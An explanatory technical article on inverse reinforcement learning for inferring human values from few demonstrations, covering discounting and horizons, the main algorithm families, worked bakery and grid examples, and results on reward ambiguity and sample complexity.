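# Learning human values from sparse feedback in inverse reinforcement learning

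## The problem of inferring what people want from a few observations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that the designer doesn't have to specify a reward function by hand (see the survey by Arora and Doshi, 2018). A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, to represent what the agent values there. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while IRL infers the reward function from the behaviour.

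Steinhardt and Evans write on the AI Alignment Forum that they are interested in IRL because of a proposal, which they associate above all with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems could use it to learn human values. They also point out that nobody observes a person's values directly, which is the basic difficulty. The learner (the algorithm that infers the values) has some recorded actions and perhaps a few answers to questions, and must fill in the rest with assumptions.

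### States, rewards and delay

IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. The model has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The model also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward t steps from now therefore counts for γ^t times its full value, and the agent cares about the sum of these discounted rewards.

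Suppose a person is three steps from a restaurant where dinner is worth 10 to them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the dinner is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 from where they stand. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25.

These two figures are values in the technical sense. The value V of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value Q of a state and an action is the same expectation when the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The two fit together in a simple recursion:

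Q(state, action) = R(state, action) + γ × expected V(next state)

For the best possible policy, V in each state is the largest Q available there. On the street, working backwards from the restaurant gives the four positions values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at γ = 0.9, and 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 at γ = 0.5.

Suppose there is a bakery at the starting point, with a pastry worth 3 that the person can have at once but that spoils their appetite and ends the outing. A person with γ = 0.9 walks past because the dinner's discounted value is 7.29, which is more than 3. A person with γ = 0.5 buys the pastry because the dinner's discounted value is only 1.25. Both people assign the same values to the dinner and the pastry, and differ only in how they treat delay. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.67.

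The planning horizon is how far ahead rewards count. It can be a hard limit. With a limit of two steps, a person choosing between a pastry now and a dinner three steps later buys the pastry, however good the dinner is. A discount factor γ has a similar but more gradual effect, because it weights successive rewards by 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough horizon of ten steps at γ = 0.9 and two steps at γ = 0.5.

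### Running the inference backwards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated it formally. The learner is given the states, the actions, the transition function and a record of behaviour, and has to infer the reward function. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms take the person's entire policy as given. The third, for what they call the more realistic case, uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, an ambiguity that has occupied the field since. The problem is related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring preferences from choices.

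We can't infer a person's reward function from their behaviour without assuming something about how the two are related. For example, seeing someone walk past a bakery is evidence about what they like only if we assume something about how their likes affect where they walk. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and every IRL algorithm contains one. The simplest behavioural model assumes the person is optimal, meaning that they always take an action with the highest Q-value. This model is brittle because a single mistake by the person would rule out their true reward function.

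Many algorithms assume instead that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

P(action in state) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) / sum of exp(β × Q(state, a)) over all actions a

Here Q is the optimal action value and β is a positive number that sets how strictly choice follows value. For the person with γ = 0.9, walking on is worth 7.29 and the pastry 3, so they walk on about 99% of the time at β = 1 but only about 61% at β = 0.1. A choice that looks odd under a reward function makes that function less probable without ruling it out. But the model treats mistakes as random noise, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways. If someone repeats the same mistake,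 a learner that assumes noise will start to interpret the mistake as a preference.

### Why not simply copy the person?

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations more directly than IRL. It treats them as ordinary labelled data, with the state as input and the person's action as the correct answer, and fits a policy without a reward function. It does poorly in states that the person never visited. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this poor generalisation to matching actions one step at a time, whereas IRL fits behaviour over many steps.

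The main case for inferring a reward is that it applies in situations outside the data. If the street to the restaurant closes, a record of the person's usual steps contains nothing about the side streets, but a learner that has assigned a reward of 10 to dinner and has a map can plan a detour that nobody demonstrated. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward function usually describes a task much more briefly than a policy does, and that it allows a system to outperform the person it learned from. Steinhardt and Evans note that people and software have different actions available to them, which is a further problem for copying. A program could never do most of what people do in films and history books, so it can copy little from them.

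Designers also turn to IRL because they often cannot write down the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used it to learn tasks from an expert's demonstrations. Their example was driving, where the designer knows roughly what matters but would struggle to say how to weigh one thing against another.

The strongest argument for learning a reward is that it can be used in new situations, but that use has the least theoretical support. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity left in a learned reward is harmless as long as the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. They find no such guarantee for new environments.

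### Same behaviour, wrong values

People use IRL either to imitate a person or to learn what that person values. Ramachandran and Amir, who framed the problem in terms of probability distributions over rewards in 2007, distinguished learning a policy from an expert from cases where knowing the rewards is a goal in itself. Imitation succeeds if the learner behaves as the person does, or earns as much reward as they would. Skalse and Abate observe that the inferred preferences need not be true for this purpose, provided they help to reproduce the behaviour. Value learning does require the right reward function, because the aim is to know what the person cares about.

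A method can imitate an expert well without learning what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. A policy that collects as much of every feature as the expert does gets the same total reward whatever the weights are, so the algorithm can match the expert's performance with the wrong weights.

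Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, its accuracy might fall below 99%. A learner that selects for predictive accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values. That model mispredicts few actions, but it would do a lot of harm if an assistant acted on it and arranged for the person to have more boring work.

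A system can also learn what a person wants and still imitate them badly. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A system that had correctly learned what this person wanted would just log in, while a perfect imitator would reset the passwords too.

A common way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), Gleave and colleagues object that this shows only how the policy behaves in the test environment, and that the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one. If the policy behaves badly, the test also cannot show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise it. Good behaviour in the test environment is therefore evidence of imitation, but rather weak evidence that the learned reward captures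 what the person values.

### Sparse feedback and overfitting

Feedback is sparse when there are few demonstrations, comparisons or ratings relative to the number of situations in which the learner will have to infer what people want. A sparse reward, by contrast, is zero almost everywhere. For example, if a person walking down a street gets reward only from a pastry and a dinner, the reward is sparse, but a learner with a thousand recorded walks would still have plentiful feedback.

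A few demonstrations can leave much of a person's policy undetermined. A small world with 100 states and four possible actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Twenty observed actions settle the choice in at most twenty states, so at least 10⁴⁸ policies still fit the observations. The learner has to infer what the person would do in the remaining states from the structure of the problem and its own assumptions.

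Large datasets do not necessarily help. Steinhardt and Evans note that Facebook's logs contain trillions of data points, but most such data consist of short glimpses of many different people. For example, a student's reading of course notes leaves an online trace, but the exam they were studying for and the internship that followed mostly do not. Even a very large dataset may hold only a handful of useful observations about what one person is working towards over several years.

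A learner with only a few observations can easily overfit, which means it fits accidents of the data and makes worse inferences about situations it has not seen. For example, if a person once crossed the road to avoid a puddle, and the state description does not include puddles, a flexible learner may conclude that the far pavement is rewarding. That one crossing would have little effect if the learner had seen a thousand walks instead of three.

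Regularisation uses restrictions or penalties that favour simpler solutions to reduce overfitting. A learner might penalise large rewards, start from a prior belief that most places carry no reward, or plan over a shorter horizon than the person does. Any of these can suppress the puddle, but they can also suppress something the person does care about if the few demonstrations show it only faintly.

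### Three horizons

Shortening the horizon is the least obvious of these measures, and discussing it requires distinguishing three horizons. The person's horizon, γ0, is the discount factor the person used when producing the demonstrations. The effective horizon, γ̂, is the one the learner uses while inferring the reward. The deployment horizon is the one an AI system later uses to plan with the learned reward. Standard methods assume a single known discount factor and use it for all three. Xu and colleagues list 17 earlier papers that assume the person's discount factor is known.

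A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can reproduce a person's behavior and still misjudge what they want. Suppose a person with a discount factor of γ0 = 0.9 walks past a bakery to a restaurant three steps away, and the learner already values the pastry at 3. If the learner assumes γ̂ = 0.9, it infers that the dinner is worth more than 3/0.729, or about 4.1. If it assumes γ̂ = 0.5, it infers that the dinner is worth more than 3/0.125 = 24. Both inferences reproduce the walk, so they are equally good for imitation. But suppose an assistant values the dinner at 24 and plans with a discount factor of 0.9, and the restaurant is now fifteen steps away. The assistant values the trip at about 4.9 and recommends it over the pastry. The dinner is really worth 10 to the person, so the trip is worth about 2.1 to them and they would rather have the pastry.

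Xu and colleagues find that an effective horizon shorter than the person's often gives better results, especially when demonstrations are scarce. They measure how much value the resulting policy loses under the person's true reward and true discount factor. They also use γ̂ both to infer the reward and to plan on it, so the effective and deployment horizons coincide. Skalse and Abate study the inferred reward itself and find that even a mild error in the discount factor can lead to very large errors in it. The two results are compatible because a policy can perform well even when the reward it was derived from is wrong. A shorter horizon may therefore help a learner imitate a person from few demonstrations, but successful imitation does not show that the learner is any closer to what that person values.

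## How algorithms turn demonstrations into a reward

Most IRL algorithms run the same loop. They propose a reward function, work out how someone with that reward function would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward function to reduce the difference. Working out the behaviour is an ordinary planning problem, so it requires a discount factor or a fixed number of steps. Algorithms usually use the effective horizon γ̂ in this planning step.

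Suppose a learner has seen a person walk past the bakery to the restaurant three steps away. It knows that the pastry is worth 3, and it uses the discount factor γ̂ = 0.9. It first guesses that dinner is worth 2. That dinner is worth only 1.46 from the bakery, so the plan is to buy the pastry, which the person did not do. The learner raises its guess to 4, which makes dinner worth 2.92 from the bakery, still less than the pastry. At a guess of 5, dinner is worth 3.65 from the bakery and the plan matches the walk. The learner stops there, although dinner is really worth 10 to this person.

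The main families of algorithms differ in how they measure the mismatch and in which reward function they pick when many would remove it.

### Linear programming

The oldest method, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from an exact test of whether a reward function makes the demonstrated policy optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and call the person's action a₁ in every state. Let P_a be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and I the identity matrix. The person's policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every other action a,

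(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values V under the person's policy, found by solving V = R + γP_a₁V. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any alternative leads to. The current state's reward drops out because the person collects it whichever action they take. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a robot-learning course, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy in a few lines.

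The discount factor γ appears in the inverse, which equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² and so on. At γ = 0, only the reward of the next state matters. With a larger γ, rewards further along the person's route also help justify the present action.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many other useless answers. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that separates the person's policy most sharply from the alternatives:

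maximise: (sum over states of the demonstrated action's margin over the next-best action) − λ × (sum of |R| over states)

subject to the inequality above and a cap on the size of any reward. The number λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. Everything here is linear in R, so standard linear-programming software can find the solution.

In the street example, if both rewards are unknown and γ̂ = 0.9, the margin at the bakery is 0.729 × dinner − pastry. Without a penalty, the program sets the dinner reward to the cap and the pastry reward to minus the cap, which implies that the person hates pastries. With λ between 0.729 and 1, the penalty on each unit of dinner reward is larger than what that unit adds to the margin. The program therefore sets the dinner reward to 0, leaving a dislike of pastries to explain the whole walk. At γ̂ = 0.5, the dinner coefficient falls to 0.125, so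 a much weaker penalty is enough to bring the dinner reward to 0.

The basic method requires the person's action in every state, so no state is left undemonstrated. Some states' rewards may still affect none of the margins, and any positive penalty sets those rewards to exactly zero. When the learner has only sampled trajectories, Ng and Russell replace the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features. The linear program is now mostly of historical and teaching interest.

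### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy that matches the person's feature totals. Each of their k features is a number between 0 and 1, and the feature expectations of a policy π are its discounted totals:

μ(π) = expected sum over time steps t of γᵗ × features(state at t)

With weights w on the features, the policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), so the discount factor enters both when the learner counts the features in the demonstrations and when it plans. In practice, Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory off once all later rewards together could add at most a small tolerance ε. For ε = 0.1, this happens after 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and after five at γ = 0.5.

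The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. In each round, it finds the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise, it plans the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and starts the next round. When the algorithm stops, no weights let the person beat every collected policy by more than ε, so some mixture of those policies must come within ε of the person's performance under the true weights, whatever they are.

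Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrated trajectories are enough to guarantee this with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories. The method needed far fewer in the experiments. In a driving simulator, it imitated each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, it approached the expert's performance with a few trajectories. A baseline that copied the expert's action in cells it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more.

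Most of that advantage comes from the features. Abbeel and Ng had divided the grid into 64 square blocks with a constant reward within each, and the learner was given the blocks as features. A visit to one cell was therefore evidence about the reward in the other 255 cells of its block. The method generalizes to undemonstrated states by assuming that states with the same features have the same reward, which was true by construction on this grid.

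Features that the person never displayed are harder to judge. In one driving style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored other cars. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right, although the demonstrator had shown no preference between left and right. The algorithm lowers the weight of whatever its own trial policies do more often than the person, so the gap between the left and right weights reflects how much time those policies happened to spend in each lane. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, though they found the values generally sensible.

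### Maximum entropy

Many different policies, and mixtures of policies, can produce the same feature totals, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching offers no principled way to choose among them. Their solution is to choose the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy, which means the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the person's feature counts. It favours one path over another only as far as the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form:

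P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

The learner then adjusts θ to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is a simple difference:

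gradient = the person's average feature counts − the learner's expected feature counts

Suppose a person chose dinner on three evenings out of four and a pastry on the other. With all weights at zero, the model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 for dinner and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for the pastry, so the dinner weight rises and the pastry weight falls. The adjustments stop when the weights differ by about 1.10, because the model then predicts dinner with a probability of 0.75, which matches the person's choices. If the person had chosen dinner on all four evenings, no finite difference would have produced a match, and the weights would have grown without limit. Preventing this requires some penalty on the size of the weights, and the optimisation method that Ziebart and colleagues used has such an effect built in.

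Listing every path is impossible in a large world, so the algorithm makes two passes. The backward pass works back N steps from the end, where N is the horizon. For each state and action, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of every path that could follow, and these sums yield the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to compute how often the learner expects to visit each state. The published recursion has no discount factor, and Ziebart and colleagues use a large N to approximate an infinite horizon.

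"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model described over 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. It calculated each road's cost from these features, so even a road that no taxi had used received a cost. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.3% for one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choices at each junction. These percentages measure only how well the models predicted routes, since nobody had an independent record of what the drivers valued.

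The last two models differ only slightly, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. For example, suppose there are three equally good routes between two places. Route 3 splits off at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and separate later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns probabilities one junction at a time, so route 3 gets one half and the others get a quarter each. If a person uses all three equally often, their behaviour implies indifference under the first model but a dislike of route 3 under the second.

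The 2008 model handles chance less well, because it assumes that random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL (2010), drops this assumption by letting each action depend only on what the person could know at the time. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, write the model in discounted form. It keeps the usual recursion for Q, which is where the discount factor enters, but changes the state value and the rule for choosing:

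V(state) = log of the sum of exp(Q(state, a)) over all actions a

P(action in state) = exp(Q(state, action) − V(state))

The first line replaces the usual maximum over actions with a soft maximum that counts every good option. Two options worth 3 each give a state a value of 3.69 instead of 3, and this bonus for having a choice gives routes 1 and 2 their proper share of the probability.

Maximum causal entropy IRL was the most popular formulation of IRL in 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) keeps the softmax model of choice but avoids the usual loop. It first trains a classifier to estimate how likely the person is to take each action, then recovers the reward through repeated regressions. Its results match or beat those of maximum-entropy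 IRL.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study entropy-regularised IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the horizon is a fixed number of steps. They prove that the excess error in predicting trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier results. Reducing this error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times implied by the earlier bounds.

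They prove the same rate for the squared error in the reward weights, without requiring the person to have visited every state. But their error measure counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. The learner could therefore be badly wrong about a combination that barely changes the person's behaviour and still satisfy the bound.

### Neural-network rewards and adversarial training

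Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the deep-learning version of these ideas. It replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so the designer need not list in advance which features might matter to the reward. Training alternates between two opposing steps. One changes the reward to make the demonstrations score as far above the learner's own behaviour as possible. The other runs reinforcement learning on the new reward, which raises the learner's score again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that maximum causal entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning, a closely related method that aims only to copy behaviour, share this adversarial structure.

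The discount factor affects both the planning inside the reinforcement-learning step and the weights in the comparison. At γ = 0.9, the person's action at step 44 has about 1% of the weight of their first action. The comparison also covers only states that the person or the learner visits. For all other states, the network extrapolates the reward, and the training objective does not check the result.

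Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. Newer methods avoid the full reinforcement-learning run by alternating one round of policy improvement with one small change to the reward. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also limits how much each update can change the reward. In theory, this makes the demonstrations more probable with each update, provided the learner can compute its policies exactly. In their tests on simulated robots and a dataset of animal behaviour, the algorithm matched or surpassed the best existing methods.

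They also show that several of the non-adversarial methods explicitly or implicitly maximise the probability of the person's behaviour, which amounts to closing the gap between the person's expected return and the learner's. This is an imitation objective, so any accuracy in the reward is a by-product and has to come from the structure of the network and the variety of the demonstrations.

### Bayesian inference

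The methods described so far settle on one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every candidate, given the demonstrations. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The probability of one observed choice under a candidate reward function R, written P(action in state | R), is therefore proportional to exp(β × Q*), where Q* is the optimal action value under R. Bayes' rule then gives

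P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × product of P(action in state | R) over the observed choices

The first factor, P(R), is the prior, the learner's belief about the reward before it saw any behaviour. The discount factor enters through Q*, which the learner has to compute by solving a planning problem for each candidate reward.

There are far too many possible reward functions to check them all, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new function is. To save computation, it replans only when the change alters the best policy. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited approximate the full distribution. In tests on randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the average of these samples was closer to the true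 reward than the reward found by Ng and Russell's algorithm. One of the simulated people in those tests planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task's horizon, so the method tolerated at least a small error about the horizon.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under a particular prior, when the person acts optimally and their whole policy is known. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the Bayesian approach but needs much less computation for each step of the random walk. It scales better than PolicyWalk and extends this kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

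Suppose the learner knows that the pastry is worth 3 and has only two candidates for the value of dinner, 10 and 4. It starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, and uses γ̂ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. If dinner is worth 10, walking on has a value of 7.29, which is 4.29 more than the pastry, so the person walks on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 4.29)) = 0.895. If dinner is worth 4, walking on has a value of 2.92, almost the same as the pastry, and the probability is 0.490. The learner watches the person for three evenings. The person walks on during the first two and buys the pastry on the third.

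| Evening | Choice | Probability if dinner is worth 10 | Probability if dinner is worth 4 | Updated probability that dinner is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks on | 0.895 | 0.490 | 0.65 |
| 2 | walks on | 0.895 | 0.490 | 0.77 |
| 3 | buys the pastry | 0.105 | 0.510 | 0.41 |

Two walks raise the probability of the higher value to 77%, and one pastry then lowers it to 41%. With so few observations, one unusual evening can reverse the conclusion.

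The learner's next move depends on how it summarises this distribution. The most probable reward for dinner is now 4, and a learner planning with that reward would buy the pastry. The average reward over both candidates is 6.44, which has a value of 4.70 from the bakery, so a learner planning with the average would walk on. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average reward minimises the expected loss, given the distribution. They also warn that the most probable reward function can be unrepresentative when the distribution has several peaks.

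The learner can also use the distribution to predict behavior in situations that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a second bakery, with the same pastry, stands one step from the restaurant. The person would walk past it with probability 0.95 if dinner is worth 10 and 0.57 if it is worth 4. Weighting these by 0.41 and 0.59 gives a 73% chance that the person walks past. If the street also has a bookshop that the person never had a chance to enter, the three evenings provide no evidence about its reward, so the learner's belief about that reward is still the prior.

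Repeating the calculation with γ̂ = 0.5 reverses the result. At the bakery, dinner is now worth either 1.25 or 0.5, so both candidates predict that the person will usually buy the pastry. The two walks are unlikely under both candidates, but less unlikely if dinner is worth 10. After the same three evenings, the probability that dinner is worth 10 is 61% instead of 41%.

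## What a few demonstrations leave undetermined

After three evenings at the bakery, the learner assigned a 41% probability to dinner being worth 10. That uncertainty was estimation error from seeing only three choices, and a few hundred more evenings would remove nearly all of it. But the learner already knew what the pastry was worth and was considering only two possible values for dinner. A learner without that information also faces ambiguity, which remains however long it watches, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour.

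### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it passes Ng and Russell's test whatever the person does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any constant reward has the same effect. A learner could also assign a positive reward to each action it saw and zero to every other action, which would fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

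Potential-based shaping produces less obvious alternatives. It changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The bonus γφ(s′) for entering a state cancels against the charge φ(s′) for leaving it one step later, because that charge is discounted by γ. Over a whole outing, only −φ(starting state) is left, provided the potential is zero once the outing ends. Every plan from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, as Cao and colleagues recount, that this holds whatever the transition function is. The cancellation does require the planner to use the same γ.

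Suppose γ = 0.9 on the street, and φ is 0 at the bakery and 8.1, 9 and 10 at the next three positions. Leaving the bakery then earns 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, the next two steps earn nothing, and dinner earns 10 − 10 = 0. Under this reward, the person values leaving the bakery and places no value on dinner. Turning back earns −8.1, so they gain nothing by leaving repeatedly. They still compare 7.29 with a pastry worth 3 and walk on. We can't distinguish this reward from the true one by watching the person on this street, however many evenings we watch.

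Suppose roadworks close the street one step past the bakery, and there is no detour. The real person would buy the pastry. A learner that stored a reward of 7.29 for walking on from the bakery would send them into a dead end. The full formula would penalize standing still at the dead end, because it depends on the next state. But a learner that stores one number per state and action has calculated those penalties from the old map.

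Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe all the possible answers at once. Their feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the person's policy is optimal, and each member has the form

r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) × [1 if the person never takes a in s, otherwise 0] + V(s) − γ × expected V(next state)

Here ζ can be any non-negative function, and V can be any function of the state. For an untaken action, ζ(s, a) is how much worse it is than the person's own choice. If the person is optimal, we can infer from their behaviour that the untaken action is no better, but not how much worse it is. The terms in V are potential-based shaping with φ = −V, and V is the value of each state under the resulting reward. Setting ζ and V to zero gives the zero reward.

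At the bakery, V is 7.29 and the pastry is worth 7.29 − ζ. The pastry's true value, 3, corresponds to ζ = 4.29. Setting ζ = 0 makes the pastry as good as the walk, while ζ = 100 makes it something the person would try very hard to avoid.

People who sometimes choose the worse option reveal more. Under the softmax model of choice used in maximum causal entropy IRL, the frequency of each action shows how much worse it is than the others, so ζ drops out. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are then exactly

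r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(next state)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random their choices are. V can still be any function. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all, which leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

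Setting V to zero gives r = λ log π(a|s), a reward that depends only on how likely the person is to take each action. For someone who walks past the bakery 99% of the time, with λ = 1, walking on gets a reward of −0.01 and getting the pastry gets −4.6. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to behaviour cloning. A learner can therefore run an IRL algorithm, fit the behaviour perfectly and learn only a copy of the policy.

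All these results assume the learner knows how the person's reward produces their choices, and the ambiguity grows if the learner must also infer the person's irrationality.

### How fast estimation error falls

In practice, the learner has only estimates of the person's policy and of the transition function. Metelli and colleagues bound the error this causes in the feasible set. For every reward in the true set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it, in each state and action, by at most

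[ζ(s, a) if the learner wrongly believes that the person takes a in s, otherwise 0] + γ × |error in expected V(next state)|

The ζ part vanishes once the learner has correctly identified one action that the person takes in each state. The remaining part comes from errors in the learner's model of the environment. Those errors are multiplied by V, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ) times the largest reward, so the same model error can have a larger effect when the horizon is long.

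*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how much data any method needs, in the worst case, to estimate the whole feasible set to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The number of samples is at least of the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

for a horizon of H steps, S states and A actions. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by eight, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by four.

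These figures are for a learner that can request a sample in any state, which is rarely possible with people. For a learner with only a fixed set of recordings, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports an earlier upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/ε². The factor C* is larger when the recordings cover the relevant situations poorly.

The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for entropy-regularised IRL rests on different assumptions. It assumes that the learner sees n independent trajectories and can plan in the environment, and that every combination of the reward's d feature weights affects behaviour. This last assumption removes the ambiguity before the learner sees any data. If it fails, the analysis works only if it ignores the combinations that have no effect.

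Near the best-fitting weights, the squared error in the weights and the error in predicting trajectories are the same up to constant factors. The 1/n rate therefore describes how quickly the model learns to match behaviour, and it applies to recovering the reward only as far as the reward affects behaviour. Because the rate is for the squared error, halving the error in the weights takes about four times as many demonstrations.

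| Result | What it assumes | What it measures | How error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | n trajectories, known features | loss of performance compared with the person | 1/√n |
| *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | n samples from any state and action | error in the whole feasible set | 1/√n |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | n trajectories, known features, no ambiguity in the weights | mismatch in trajectories, and squared error in the weights | 1/n |

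Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the person behaves as the model assumes and actions have deterministic outcomes, no method can reduce the squared error in the reward weights below order d/n. If the person does not behave as the model assumes, more data bring the learner closer to the best reward in its class, but that reward may still predict the person's behavior poorly.

The main theorem applies only once n passes a threshold, which rises when some combination of weights has little effect on behaviour. A version without the threshold has a looser bound. The 1/n rate may therefore offer little practical guidance when there are only a handful of demonstrations, and the paper leaves tests on practical problems to future work.

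### Ten walks from home and one from the market

In this example, a person moves one square at a time through a town of nine squares. The person always chooses optimally and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The outing ends when the person reaches the restaurant or the bookshop.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | empty | market | bookshop |
| **Centre** | empty | underpass | empty |
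| **Bottom** | home | empty | restaurant |

The learner has the reward values for dinner (10) and for the market, home and the empty squares (0), but not for visiting the bookshop or walking through the underpass.

The person walks from home along the bottom row to the restaurant ten times, but the last nine walks add no information to the first. Dinner is two steps away, so the walk is worth 8.1. The bookshop is four steps away and could be worth up to 8.1 / 0.9⁴ = 12.3 without changing the route, so the person may like it more than dinner. The underpass could be worth up to 1.9 before a detour through it became worthwhile. It could also be unpleasant to any degree, because the person had no reason to go there.

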